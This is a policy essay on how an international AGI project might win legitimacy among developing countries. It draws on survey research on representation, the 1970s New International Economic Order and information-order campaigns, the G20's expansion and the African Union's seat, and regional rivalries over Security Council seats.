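Some Americans may even prefer to share control. Another survey experiment, Brutger and Clark's *At What Cost?*, found that American liberals disliked US dominance of international organisations because it made those organisations seem less fair. A project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the votes could therefore lose some support at home.

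Developing countries would make up most of a conference of 190 states, so the Germans and Americans who accepted majority voting were in effect accepting that poorer countries might outvote them. They might be less willing to accept this for AGI, which has military uses and could determine which countries are rich.

### One's own seat or somebody else's

An Indian might welcome a seat for India and be indifferent to one for Kenya. Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera come closest to testing this in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*. In 2019 they surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. In this conjoint experiment, respondents chose between designs for the UN with nine features that varied at random, including who appoints delegates, how many votes each country has and which countries hold vetoes. Because the features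 varied independently, researchers can estimate how each one affected respondents' choices.

The respondents' preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that people in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their governments' existing vetoes, while people in the other three countries disliked the current arrangement. But both groups favoured giving vetoes to other major countries as well. They would also rather add a chamber of directly elected representatives than leave the UN as it is. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that accept them.

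So self-interest matters, but people will also support influence for others. That support may not extend far beyond the major powers. "Other major countries" presumably includes India and perhaps Brazil, but probably not Kenya. Similarly, in older polls collected by the Council on Foreign Relations, majorities on average wanted Germany and Japan on the Security Council, but only pluralities wanted India, Brazil and South Africa.

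The effect of real seats can also be tested on the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members serve two-year terms. In *A Seat at the Table*, Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024) compared opinion of the UN in countries that joined the Council with opinion in countries that did not over the same period. In Gallup surveys of six new members and 84 other countries, joining raised approval of the UN by about 4 percentage points. Pew surveys of ten new members, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, gave estimates of 4 or 5 points, depending on the comparison group.

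India is an example of how this might happen. The researchers analysed 1,771 articles from *The Times of India* published between 2010 and 2013. During India's term in 2011 and 2012, coverage of the UN became slightly more positive and included less about India's lack of influence. The amount of coverage rose when the term began but did not fall when it ended, so tone is a better explanation than familiarity.

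A gain of 4 points means that about one person in 25 changed their mind. Some of that gain may be a response to benefits rather than to the seat itself, because powerful states often give temporary members aid or other concessions in return for their votes. The comparison also assumes that opinion in both groups of countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, which the researchers had not yet tested in this draft. The sample contains no African country, and Clark and colleagues measured only how people respond to their own country's seat, so their results don't show that Nigerians would feel represented by Kenya.

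### What elites say

Officials and politicians know more about international bodies than most citizens do, and they are more involved in deciding whether to join one. In *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen used interviews from 2017 to 2019 with 722 members of elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. About half were politicians, party officials, civil servants or diplomats, and the others worked in business, research, the media or civil society.

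If formal representation drove confidence, elites should trust the bodies in which their country has a better position. The percentages with "quite a lot" or "a great deal" of confidence show no such simple pattern:

| Body | Formal representation | Brazil | Philippines | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | Brazil and South Africa are members | 60 | 43 | 30 |
| IMF | Votes weighted largely by economic size | 63 | 44 | 37 |
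| World Trade Organization | Equal | 73 | 48 | 39 |
| World Health Organization | Equal | 93 | 88 | 84 |

South African elites trust the G20 less than Philippine elites do, even though South Africa is a member and the Philippines is not. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of membership, since South African elites have little confidence in most of the bodies in the survey, whatever South Africa's position in them. The two organisations with equal representation get very different ratings, probably because people view trade so differently from health.

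The researchers also asked each person how much influence their country had in the IMF, the UN climate convention and the Security Council. People who thought their country had more influence did not have significantly more confidence in any of the three bodies, but people who were more satisfied with a body's fairness and effectiveness did. For the IMF, each extra point of satisfaction with its fairness roughly doubled the odds that a person had confidence in it.

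This weakens the case for seats, but by less than it seems to. The estimated effects of influence are all positive, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Each step up a four-point scale raises the estimated odds of confidence by between 23 and 48 per cent. The analysis also controls for perceived fairness, so if a Brazilian found the IMF fairer because Brazil had gained influence, part of the effect of influence would be counted as an effect of fairness. Tallberg and Verhaegen report that the two ratings are only weakly correlated, which suggests this problem is not large. *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance* also attributes confidence to satisfaction with an institution's democracy, effectiveness and fairness, but its 860 interviews took place in the same years and are probably from the same survey, so it probably adds little independent support.

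Tallberg and Verhaegen infer that governments which demand more votes in the name of legitimacy are probably using the word to extract concessions. They may be right, but the demands would matter just as much. A government can want a vote because votes are useful, and refuse to join without one even if its diplomats privately think the institution is fair.

Elite opinion is also not a substitute for public opinion. Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, in *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy*, found a notable gap in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States, with citizens generally more sceptical of international organizations than elites were. An offer that satisfied Brazil's foreign ministry might still be unpopular with the Brazilian public.

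### Opinion on AI itself

In the most relevant experiment on AI, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

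Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was only about 3 points, but it varied by country. People in Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules, as did Germans and Britons. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. So Americans, whose country would lead an allied project, seem less keen on international control than the publics their country would need to persuade.

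This doesn't mean that Indians or Brazilians would welcome the allied project. The researchers did not specify who would write the international rules, and many respondents may have imagined something like the UN rather than a treaty among nine mostly rich states. The researchers also did not test seats or voting rights, or ask whether people would trust Washington or Beijing to govern AI. The sample did not include Kenya, Nigeria or Indonesia.

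The results bear on whether new members would vote to slow down. Most choices favoured safety in Brazil, South Africa and India, though by smaller margins than in Britain, Germany and the United States, and only modestly in India. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others. If governments share that group's views, an Indian delegate might be less cautious than the average Indian. Preferring safety in general is also a much weaker commitment than supporting a halt to a particular training run, especially one that promised cheaper medicine.

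### Could delivered benefits replace seats?

One argument for relying on benefits is that a project can offer AI services to every country, but it can have only so many founders before every major decision becomes a long negotiation. Making India the tenth founder might please Indians, but it would give Nigerians nothing, whereas a free medical AI could help both. The surveys support relying on benefits up to a point. Equal benefits raised confidence at least as much as an equal say, and elites seemed to judge institutions more by their fairness and effectiveness than by their own country's influence. Similarly, environmental treaties that offered assistance to developing countries had far more ratifications.

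However, Dellmuth and colleagues' experiment presented equal benefits to participants as a fact. An AGI project would start with a promise, which outsiders would have to believe for years before they saw much benefit. They would also know that whoever provides access to a model can cut off that access, and nobody in these experiments had to weigh a benefit against the chance of losing it.

A weaker party is usually protected because the stronger one needs something from it. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026), a conceptual essay with no survey data, gives a reason to doubt that this protection would last. It argues that colonial economies, however brutal, depended on the labour of the people they exploited, while an economy run by AGI might need neither the labour nor the markets of poor countries. In its worst case, those countries' political leverage collapses.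 The essay is not about membership of an AGI project, but it fairly clearly implies that founders would be generous while they needed other countries to respect the training ban, and could become less so once their lead was secure.

A vote would protect a country's benefits only if it could stop the founders from withdrawing them. Under Forethought's plan, the United States can win any ordinary decision alone, so if Kenya joined with an ordinary newcomer's vote, it could object to losing its access but could not prevent it. The worry about withdrawal is therefore a good argument for founding membership or a veto, but a poor one for the kind of seat that most Global South states could realistically get.

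The founders could make benefits hard to withdraw in other ways, such as paying in advance or putting chips in the recipients' own data centres. They could also agree not to cut benefits without the consent of most recipient countries. This would give those countries real power over the issue that affects them most directly, without access to model weights or a say over training. The founders could still break such a rule, so benefits already in a country's hands would be safer.

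None of this would guarantee that ordinary people gained. Lechuga López and Lara expect well-connected elites in the Global South to keep their place in an AI-driven economy while poorer people lose theirs, and a government's seat could do much more to protect those elites than to protect poorer people.

A survey could test the argument fairly cheaply. Researchers could offer people in India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya the same package of AI access, and randomly vary whether the founders could cancel it on their own, whether the respondent's country had a seat, and whether a neighbouring country had one instead. If a guarantee against cancellation raised acceptance as much as a seat did, the founders could offer that guarantee to far more countries than they could admit.

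## Earlier campaigns for a new economic and information order

In the 1970s, developing countries used their majority at the UN to try to rewrite two sets of rules they had played little part in making, one for the world economy and one for news and communications. They prevailed in UN debates but got little of what they asked for. The two campaigns are therefore useful evidence of what India or Kenya could achieve from outside an AGI project.

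### The New International Economic Order

The UN began with 51 members, and by 1962 decolonisation had raised the number to 110. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so the Group of 77 (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, could outvote everyone else when its members voted together. Gilman (2015) explains in *The New International Economic Order* why G77 members saw 1974 as their opportunity. Over the previous winter, the oil exporters' cartel OPEC had raised the price of oil and kept it high without suffering military or financial reprisals, and exporters of copper and coffee hoped to do the same.

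At Algeria's request, the Assembly held a special session on raw materials, and on 1 May 1974 it adopted a declaration and a programme of action. In the United Nations' *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974), governments noted that developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income. They also objected that the economic system dated from a time when most of those countries were not yet independent. Their main demands, set out in the accompanying United Nations programme of action, were:

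- a link between the prices of the raw materials they exported and the manufactured goods they imported, with help for producers' associations like OPEC
- access to modern technology on better terms, and help in developing their own
- a code of conduct for multinational companies, alongside a right to nationalise foreign property
- debt relief, a fuller part in the IMF's decisions and fairer voting rights at the World Bank

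Most items in the programme began with "all efforts should be made", and Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding in any case.

The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote, which gave a misleading impression of agreement. The American ambassador, John Scali, told delegates that the United States strongly disapproved of some provisions and had "in no sense endorsed them" (United Nations, *2229th Plenary Meeting*, 1974). He objected especially to a right to nationalise without a duty to pay compensation under international law. The United States had not objected during the adoption because doing so at the last minute would have deepened the divisions. Governments can let a text pass without intending to carry it out, so any AI resolution that the UN adopts by consensus may also have less support than it appears to have.

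Meanwhile, the United States had tried offering aid instead of rule changes. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, part of its official diplomatic history, quotes Secretary of State Henry Kissinger privately calling the special session "a lousy idea" and settling on a "damage-limiting" strategy. Kissinger had officials prepare a $4 billion relief package for the countries worst hit by the economic crisis, partly to counter a Pakistani proposal for a special UN fund. The Treasury resisted the package even though it involved no new request for American money. The developing countries then added Pakistan's fund to their own programme and presented relief and new rules as a single proposal, and the Americans withdrew their offer. A more generous offer might have done better. But these governments did not accept emergency aid in place of rule changes, even though some of them badly needed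 the aid.

The campaign faded within a decade. Expensive oil was a disaster for the developing countries that imported it, while those that exported it grew rich and became less interested in global redistribution. Kissinger worked to widen the split. *The Third World Demanded Global Redistribution in the 1970s* (2022), a review of a history by Franczak, describes a mix of concessions and bilateral deals meant to pacify and divide the South. In *Our Planet*, Franczak adds that Kissinger avoided outright refusal partly to keep the support of West European allies, who depended far more than the United States did on Southern oil and other commodities. Treasury Secretary William Simon opposed even the concessions. President Ronald Reagan ended the discussion at a summit in Cancún in 1981, when he announced that the United States would no longer talk about changing how the world economy was governed.

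The Latin American debt crisis followed in 1982. Governments that could not repay their loans turned to the IMF and the World Bank, which demanded market reforms in return. Jamaica's prime minister, Michael Manley, was among the leaders who wanted a new economic order, but his government had already accepted an IMF programme in 1977 that required a 30 per cent devaluation, cuts in public sector pay and the sale of state assets, as Getachew (2019) recounts in *When Jamaica Led the Postcolonial Fight Against Exploitation*.

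The debt crisis came after Reagan's refusal, so it cannot explain why the West said no, though it destroyed what bargaining power the debtors had left. In 2015 Gilman argued that Northern leaders had defeated the campaign deliberately, helped by choices made by Southern governments. In *The NIEO as Usable Past* (2023), Gilman calls the failure "broadly overdetermined". The later judgement is more convincing. A united G77 could have passed stronger resolutions, but the Assembly would still have had no control over IMF votes, patents or bank loans.

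### The New World Information and Communication Order

The second campaign was about news. A handful of Western agencies, chiefly Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, supplied most of the foreign news in the world's newspapers. Even news about Nigeria reached readers in Nairobi through a London company, and Londoners seldom read about either country unless there was a coup or a famine. Non-aligned governments wanted a more balanced flow of news and the means to produce more of their own. They took the complaint to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, where they also had a majority.

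UNESCO gave the problem to a commission led by Seán MacBride, an Irish Nobel peace laureate. Its other members came from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. The commission's report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), known as the MacBride report, criticised corporate control of the media and suggested ways to make media production possible in poorer countries.

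The American and British governments condemned the report as an attack on press freedom that would license state control of the media. This was unfair to the commission, which also treated censorship and government control as problems, but it was a more reasonable worry about the wider campaign. Many of the governments that wanted a new order censored their own newspapers, and a Soviet-backed draft declaration that UNESCO members debated in 1976 would have made states responsible for the international activities of media under their jurisdiction. The commission also wrote that there was "no place for the universal application of preconceived models" of communication, which a censor could easily have taken as permission.

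An AGI project would face a similar difficulty. Some excluded governments would want access to powerful AI to monitor their own citizens, and the founders could cite them to dismiss other governments' fair complaints about being excluded.

### The United States and UNESCO

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain followed a year later. The information order was only one of their reasons, as both also complained about the agency's management and politics. The American departure alone cost UNESCO about a quarter of its budget. In 1989 UNESCO adopted a new communication strategy built around the free flow of information, which in effect ended the campaign. Britain rejoined only in 1997, and the United States in 2003.

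The next break was over Palestine's membership, not news agencies. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in 2011, and American law forbids funding UN bodies that do so. The United States stopped paying its share of the budget, which NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* puts at roughly 22 per cent at the time. It lost its vote in 2013 and decided in 2017 to leave. It rejoined in 2023 under President Biden, and about two years later the Trump administration announced a third withdrawal.

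The U.S. State Department (2025) objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine and its "outsized focus" on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which the department called a globalist agenda. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that Democratic administrations had also opposed Palestine's admission. The United States remains a full member until its withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. *美国将退出* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网), reported that in January President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, and that in September the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group.

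### What carries over to an AGI project

A UN majority would have no more power over an AGI project than it had over the IMF. The General Assembly could call on the founders to share their models, but the chips, data centres and model weights would stay where they were. Excluded states that want influence therefore need either real power inside the project or control of something the founders cannot do without. In 1974 that resource was oil. The closest equivalent in AI is the supply chain for advanced chips, and Forethought's plan gives four rich states founding seats because of their role in it.

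Membership alone is not enough to make an institution legitimate to its members. Brazil and India had belonged to the IMF since the 1940s, yet both joined the campaign to change how it was run, so membership had evidently not persuaded them that the rules were fair. If an AGI project admitted them on similar terms, with a seat but few votes, they might campaign against it from within.

Kissinger's bilateral deals also suggest how the rest of the G77 might see such an offer. If the founders admitted only India and Brazil, other developing countries could reasonably suspect them of trying to split the group. The group might split even if nobody intended it, because a state with a growing stake in the project would have less reason to argue for those outside, much as the oil exporters lost interest in redistribution. Published criteria that any country could meet would make the offer look less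 like a bribe, but criteria that only India could afford to meet would not help much.

The UNESCO exits show the risk of giving developing countries too much power. If they could outvote Washington on important questions in an AGI project, the project would need to be able to survive an American departure. UNESCO carried on after losing about a quarter of its budget, but an AGI project might not survive losing most of the leading developers and the half of its chips that Forethought would put on American soil. This is the best argument for the large American vote, and it applies whichever party is in power, since both have consistently opposed Palestine's admission to UNESCO.

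Palestine's admission also points to a possible flaw in Forethought's voting rules. Rejecting an applicant is a major decision, which Washington could not make alone. If applicants who meet the conditions are admitted unless members reject them, the project might admit a state that Congress refused to be associated with. It would be safer to settle the disputed cases before the treaty is signed. The State Department's complaint about the Sustainable Development Goals points to another problem. The benefits that would make the project attractive in Nairobi could make it look like another development agency to its critics in Washington.

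An AGI treaty that excluded developing countries would in one respect be harder to defend than the postwar economic rules that the G77 attacked. The designers of those rules could say that most developing countries were not yet independent, whereas anyone drafting an AGI treaty now would be leaving out existing states on purpose.

Some of the old demands had more success in climate negotiations. Gilman sees them in the G77's argument that rich countries should accept binding obligations that poor ones do not, and should provide technology and aid. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound only developed countries to cut emissions. Developing countries had more leverage in these negotiations because rich countries could not stabilise the climate without them. Most developing countries could not afford a training run large enough to break an AGI project's limit, so their compliance would be worth less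 to the project. Compliance by India, or by any state able to host a competitor's data centres, would be worth more than Kenya's.

Advanced economies' share of world output also fell from about 80 per cent in 1974 to 57 per cent in 2009, on Gilman's figures. As Southern economies have grown, they have become more valuable as customers and investors, and their governments have become harder to push into an IMF programme. These governments' requests for computing capacity and training resemble the technology demands of 1974, but the countries have less in common than they did then. China accounts for much of the growth, and a bloc that could not reconcile oil importers with oil exporters may find it no easier to reconcile countries that can build data centres with those that cannot.

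The change in China's position may matter most. In 1974 its delegate praised the declaration at length but promised help only "within their capabilities", through bilateral channels. China was poor, and a government that disliked Western terms had few other places to get advanced technology. Chinese companies now sell or give away capable AI, and WAICO offers membership of an international organisation. If the allied project turned a country away, that country could work with China instead and would not need to win a vote at the United Nations. The founders therefore have a stronger reason than Kissinger had to make a serious offer, as long as Chinese systems stay close enough to the project's own to be worth choosing.

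## The G20, the African Union's seat and the objections of regional rivals

During the 2008 financial crisis, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada), which had led on economic policy for three decades, moved the most important talks to the G20. The G20 also includes China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so the move was a serious offer to some of the states the richest countries had resisted in the 1970s. It is probably the closest precedent for a club of rich countries that expands because it needs outsiders.

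### From finance ministers to leaders

The G20 grew out of the financial crisis that began in Thailand in 1997 and spread across Asia. In 1999 the G7 finance ministers invited their counterparts from other large economies to regular meetings. Matanda (2025) explains in *Symbolism to Transformation* that the G7 ministers wanted members with "systemic significance", meaning that trouble in any one of them could seriously damage the world economy. There were no applications or votes, and American and German officials reportedly drew up much of the list between them, including South Africa but not Nigeria or Egypt.

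For its first nine years, the G20 was a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers that drew little outside attention. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed, President George W. Bush invited the members' leaders to a summit in Washington in November 2008. The G7 was too narrow for this crisis, which had started in its own members' banks, while China held nearly $2 trillion in foreign reserves and emerging economies supplied most of the world's remaining growth. The G20 also already existed, so using it avoided an argument over which countries to include.

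In Washington the leaders agreed on a plan for financial regulation and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. Within months, the World Bank found that 17 of the 20 members had restricted trade anyway. In London in April 2009 they announced a $1.1 trillion package, mostly new lending capacity for the IMF, new IMF reserve assets and trade finance. In Pittsburgh that September they named the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation.

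It is less clear how much of this required the new members to have seats:

- *Stimulus.* China announced a spending package worth about $586 billion five days before the Washington summit opened, so the summit can't have caused it.
- *Lending to the IMF.* The London package included $500 billion in new lending capacity. The United States, Japan and the EU initially pledged about $100 billion each, China $50 billion, and Brazil, India and Russia $10 billion each. The four emerging economies therefore supplied about 16 per cent.
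- *Reserve assets.* Creating another $250 billion of these took 85 per cent of the votes at the IMF, and the G7 had about 45 per cent. The G7 needed other countries' support, but those countries could have voted at the IMF without attending a summit.

The wider membership was useful, but most of the rescue would probably have happened without it. The strongest case for the seats is that China and Brazil might have lent less to the IMF, an institution run by others, if the G7 had simply asked them for money. At the Pittsburgh summit they also got a promise of a larger share of IMF votes.

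Cooperation in the G20 weakened once the financial crisis eased. By the Toronto summit of June 2010, several European governments wanted to cut deficits, while American officials worried about ending the stimulus too soon. In Seoul that November, the members could not agree on an American proposal to limit trade surpluses. The G7 kept meeting throughout. The founders of an AGI project might likewise lose interest in India's views once they no longer needed its help, so rights written into the treaty would protect India better than goodwill earned during a crisis.

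### Was the G20 more legitimate than the G7?

The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's people. Matanda puts the G20's share at 65 per cent before the African Union joined and 80 per cent since. Such figures count the people whom the members govern. They do not measure whether anyone considers the G20 legitimate, though its supporters often cite them as proof that it is.

There is much less evidence about beliefs. In Tallberg and Verhaegen's survey, South African elites had far less confidence in the G20 than Brazilian elites did, so having a seat doesn't guarantee acceptance. But the survey can't show whether the same people would have had even less confidence in the G7.

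The behaviour of the excluded states is more informative. About 170 UN members had no seat of their own, though the EU indirectly represented some of them. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, granted in 2010 that the G20 was more representative than the G7, but objected that it was self-appointed and its membership arbitrary. Singapore organised some 30 small and medium-sized states, which asked for regular invitations and closer links with the UN but not for a return to the G7. The G20 responded in Seoul by agreeing to invite up to five guests to each summit, at least two of them African.

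Widening the group from the G7 to the G20 probably helped, but it also created a new kind of grievance. The G7 had left out Nigeria along with other developing countries, but once South Africa had a seat in the G20, Nigerians could ask why they didn't.

South Africa's admission also did little for Africa as a whole. Matanda notes that the 2008 summit ignored the collapse in the prices of Africa's commodity exports. In 2016 the G20 launched an initiative to support industrialisation in Africa and the poorest countries, but a UN survey three years later found that the intended beneficiaries had not heard of it. As the only African member, South Africa had no mandate to speak for other African states and was wary of appearing to dominate them. Kenya would be in the same position if an AGI project admitted it as its only African member.

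### A seat for 55 states

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, had attended G20 summits only as a guest. Senegal's president, Macky Sall, campaigned for a permanent seat while chairing the AU in 2022. President Joe Biden endorsed the idea that December, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed it to the other leaders in June 2023. They agreed unanimously, and Modi welcomed the AU as a member at the New Delhi summit on 9 September 2023. Great powers were competing for African goodwill and gave up very little by granting the seat. Admitting the AU also spared the G20 from choosing between Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya.

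The seat gives the AU the same status as the EU. AU representatives can attend meetings at every level, from working groups to the leaders' summit, and can withhold consent from a joint text. But the presidency rotates among the 19 member countries, so the AU never gets a year to set the agenda.

In February 2024 African leaders agreed on priorities for the G20. The Wilson Center lists these as the AU's long-term development plan, financial reform and debt restructuring, food, green energy, trade, and better credit ratings. The AU supported Brazil's new alliance against hunger at the Rio de Janeiro summit that November. Its chief negotiator, Albert Muchanga, said afterwards that membership was more than symbolic, even though the AU had not reshaped the global economic agenda. Matanda considers the debut a success because African priorities appeared in the summit's documents. This is weak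 evidence of influence, because Brazil already sympathized with most of these priorities and might have included them anyway.

The AU has two problems that a single state would not. Its Commission, which does the daily work, can't make rules for member states or enforce treaties on them, so it can't promise much on their behalf. The AU also lacks staff. Alfaro-Pelico (2026) writes in *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States’ G20 Presidency* that it has positions but not enough specialists to defend them line by line in working groups that meet at the same time. The unit that coordinates its G20 work is still not permanent.

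The AU has nevertheless argued in the energy group that abundance for Africa has to begin with universal access. In the innovation group it has argued, broadly in line with its own AI strategy, that to use AI, African clinics and farms need reliable electricity, affordable connections and local data before they need the best models. Free access to a frontier model would be of little use to a clinic without power, and an AGI project designed in Washington or Tokyo could easily overlook these needs.

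### The seat under an unfriendly host

In December 2024, South Africa became the first African country to hold the G20 presidency. The United States rejected its agenda and stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Washington asked at the last minute to send a junior diplomat to collect the gavel for its own presidency, and that President Cyril Ramaphosa refused.

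The United States then left South Africa out of every meeting in 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused its government of dishonesty and sabotage, and promised "a new G20". South Africa replies that the United States cannot revoke its membership unilaterally, according to GIS Reports' *South Africa-U.S. rift deepens after G20 snub*. This seems right but has made no practical difference, because the G20 has no charter or secretariat, as Sunny K S (2026) points out in *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?*, and the host sends the invitations. South Africa asked the other members to take a clear stance but not to boycott the meetings, and suspended its own G20 activities for the year, as Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Press Review CW 51/2025* (2025) records.

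That left the AU as Africa's only representative. SABC News reported a debate over whether the AU should boycott the Miami summit in solidarity, but it has kept attending. The agenda is much narrower than before. South Africa chaired about 130 official meetings, 25 of them at a high ministerial level, whereas the American programme has four ministerial meetings, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa’s G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026).

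At a meeting of G20 finance ministers in Asheville, North Carolina, the African Union did not use its power to object. China withheld its support from four paragraphs of the final text, so the United States had to issue it as a chair's statement instead of an agreed communiqué. The AU supported the whole text, including a passage welcoming the "successful streamlining" of the agenda, which had removed most of South Africa's proposals on development finance. The Institute for Security Studies suggests that the AU may be deliberately waiting for Britain's presidency in 2027. The AU could also lack staff, or have a reasonable fear of being treated as South Africa was.

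The AU is not a token member by the test set out earlier, because it can object to a text, attend the meetings where members negotiate, and leave. It is much less certain that the AU has gained anything material. Another article from the Institute for Security Studies reports that European analysts worry the AU could legitimise rich countries' dominance without affecting the results, and that many African leaders emphasise representation and visibility more than influence. If so, a seat with little power might satisfy governments for a while, but it would be a poor way to protect their citizens from decisions about AGI.

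An AGI treaty would make members harder to exclude, because a member such as India could point to its written rights. But the United States could still turn an Indian inspector away from a data centre in Texas. Rights that a member can exercise at home, such as holding part of an encryption key, depend much less on the host country's cooperation.

The United States has meanwhile invited states of its own choosing. Africa Intelligence's *Trump extends invitations to Tinubu and Ruto for G20 in Florida* (2026) reports that the presidents of Nigeria and Kenya will attend the Miami summit, which opens on 14 December, and that both hope to discuss bilateral business with President Trump. The invitations may benefit both countries, but they could make the AU less important as a channel and so weaken a common position, as Kissinger's bilateral deals could in the 1970s.

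### Rivals at the Security Council

The longest-running dispute over giving some developing countries higher status than others concerns the UN Security Council. Five states have permanent seats and vetoes, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats since 2004. Uniting for Consensus, a group that includes Pakistan, Argentina, Mexico, Italy and South Korea, opposes them. Each of these five countries has a neighbour or regional competitor among the four candidates.

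In 2005, Uniting for Consensus proposed adding ten elected seats to the Council, with immediate re-election allowed. It argues that elections keep members answerable to other states. This is a good argument, and Canada and Costa Rica support it though neither has an obvious rival to hold back. But it also suits Pakistan well. India and Pakistan have each served eight elected terms, so they have equal standing under the present system. A permanent seat for India would end that equality, and a veto would let India block any resolution on Kashmir, which both countries claim.

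In Latin America, Brazil's rivals would mainly lose standing. Argentina and Mexico have no territorial dispute with Brazil, but neither accepts it as the region's natural representative, and most of the region speaks Spanish, not Portuguese.

African governments have put off choosing which of them would get permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Their common position, adopted in 2005, demands at least two permanent seats with vetoes and leaves the AU to pick the holders. South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt are the usual candidates, but more than twenty years later the AU has named nobody. In 2005 the four campaigning countries offered to support two African seats if Africa dropped its demand for an immediate veto, and an AU summit refused. Changing the UN Charter at the time required 128 of 191 votes in the General Assembly. Without Africa's 53 votes, the four would have needed 128 of the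 remaining 138, and they never put their proposal to a vote.

When one state is promoted, a neighbour can lose rank, security or both. Founding membership of an AGI project would resemble a permanent seat on the UN Security Council more than an elected one, because under Forethought's plan only founders have kill switches and parts of the key. Pakistan, which has already joined WAICO, would have good reason to fear that India would get militarily useful AI first. Argentina's objection to Brazil would probably be milder.

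The size of the problem depends on which state the founders give a seat. Clark and colleagues found that a temporary Security Council seat raised approval of the UN by about 4 percentage points in the country that gained it. If an AGI seat had the same effect on approval of the project, approval among the likeliest rivals would have to fall by the amounts in the table to cancel the gain. These figures count every person equally and use rounded populations.

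| New member | People won over | Likeliest rivals | Fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 59 million | Pakistan | 23 points |
| Brazil | 9 million | Argentina and Mexico | 5 points |
| Kenya | 2 million | Nigeria and South Africa | 0.7 points |

India is so large that giving it a seat would probably raise total approval even if Pakistanis were furious. Giving Kenya a seat could lower total approval even if Nigerians were only slightly annoyed, because Nigeria has far more people. But Nigerians might equally be pleased to see an African country included, and nobody seems to have measured how people react when a neighbouring country gains status. India's case would be weaker if we counted governments instead of people, because Pakistan's government would then count as much as India's. Pakistan also has nuclear weapons, so its government's anger would matter more to the project's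 safety than its population alone would suggest.

### Ways to reduce the objections

The simplest way to answer regional rivals' objections is to admit the rivals together. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico all belong to the G20, so none of them can complain that another represents it. This works for a forum where governments only talk. In an AGI project, however, each extra founder can delay major decisions, and Washington would be very unlikely to give a kill switch to Pakistan, India's rival and a close partner of China.

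**Rotating seats** would prevent any state from staying above its neighbours for long. But rotation works better in a forum for debate than in a project that has to keep secrets. A government whose term ended could hand its part of the key to a successor, but its officials would remember what they had seen. Over ten years, a two-year seat would expose the project to five governments instead of one. India would probably also reject a temporary seat if New Zealand had a permanent one.

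Giving a seat to a regional body, as the G20 did with the AU, avoids having to choose one state to represent the region. But this requires a working organisation, and the regions with the worst rivalries often lack one. South Asia's regional body has not held a summit since 2014, largely because of the conflict between India and Pakistan. Even the AU would have difficulty in an AGI project, because its Commission would have to either share sensitive information with 55 governments or withhold it from the states it works for.

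**Elected constituencies** let a group of states choose one member to represent them all. That member then has a mandate, which South Africa never had at the G20, and the others can replace it. The contest can still be bitter. In 2019 the AU endorsed Kenya for an elected Security Council seat, but Djibouti ran anyway, and Kenya won only in the second round of the General Assembly vote in June 2020, by 129 votes to 62. Both sides accepted the result, though, and Djibouti could hope to win another time. Terms of five or six years would also expose secrets to fewer governments than two-year terms.

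Open criteria would let any state that met a published standard join, which makes exclusion less of an insult, but it is difficult to agree on the standard and then apply it. The United States now backs Poland for permanent G20 membership, and Poland's president argues it has the world's twentieth-largest economy and could speak for Central Europe as the AU speaks for Africa, as Колиниченко (2026) reports in *Навроцкий с трибуны ООН призвал принять Польшу в G20*. Spain has a larger economy but remains a guest. Russia's foreign minister says Poland has nothing to offer, according to Enikos' *Λαβρόφ κατά Πολωνίας για τη συμμετοχή της στην G20* (2026). His objection matters because every existing member has to consent, as Interia Biznes' *Departament Stanu USA popiera stałe członkostwo Polski w grupie G20* (2026) explains.

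The order of entry also matters when admission requires unanimous consent. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports and admits members by consensus. Pakistan applied within days, partly because India, once a member, could have blocked it indefinitely. China held up India's application by asking for common criteria first, and neither country has been admitted. Forethought's plan handles this better because rejecting an applicant takes a supermajority, so no single founder could do it.

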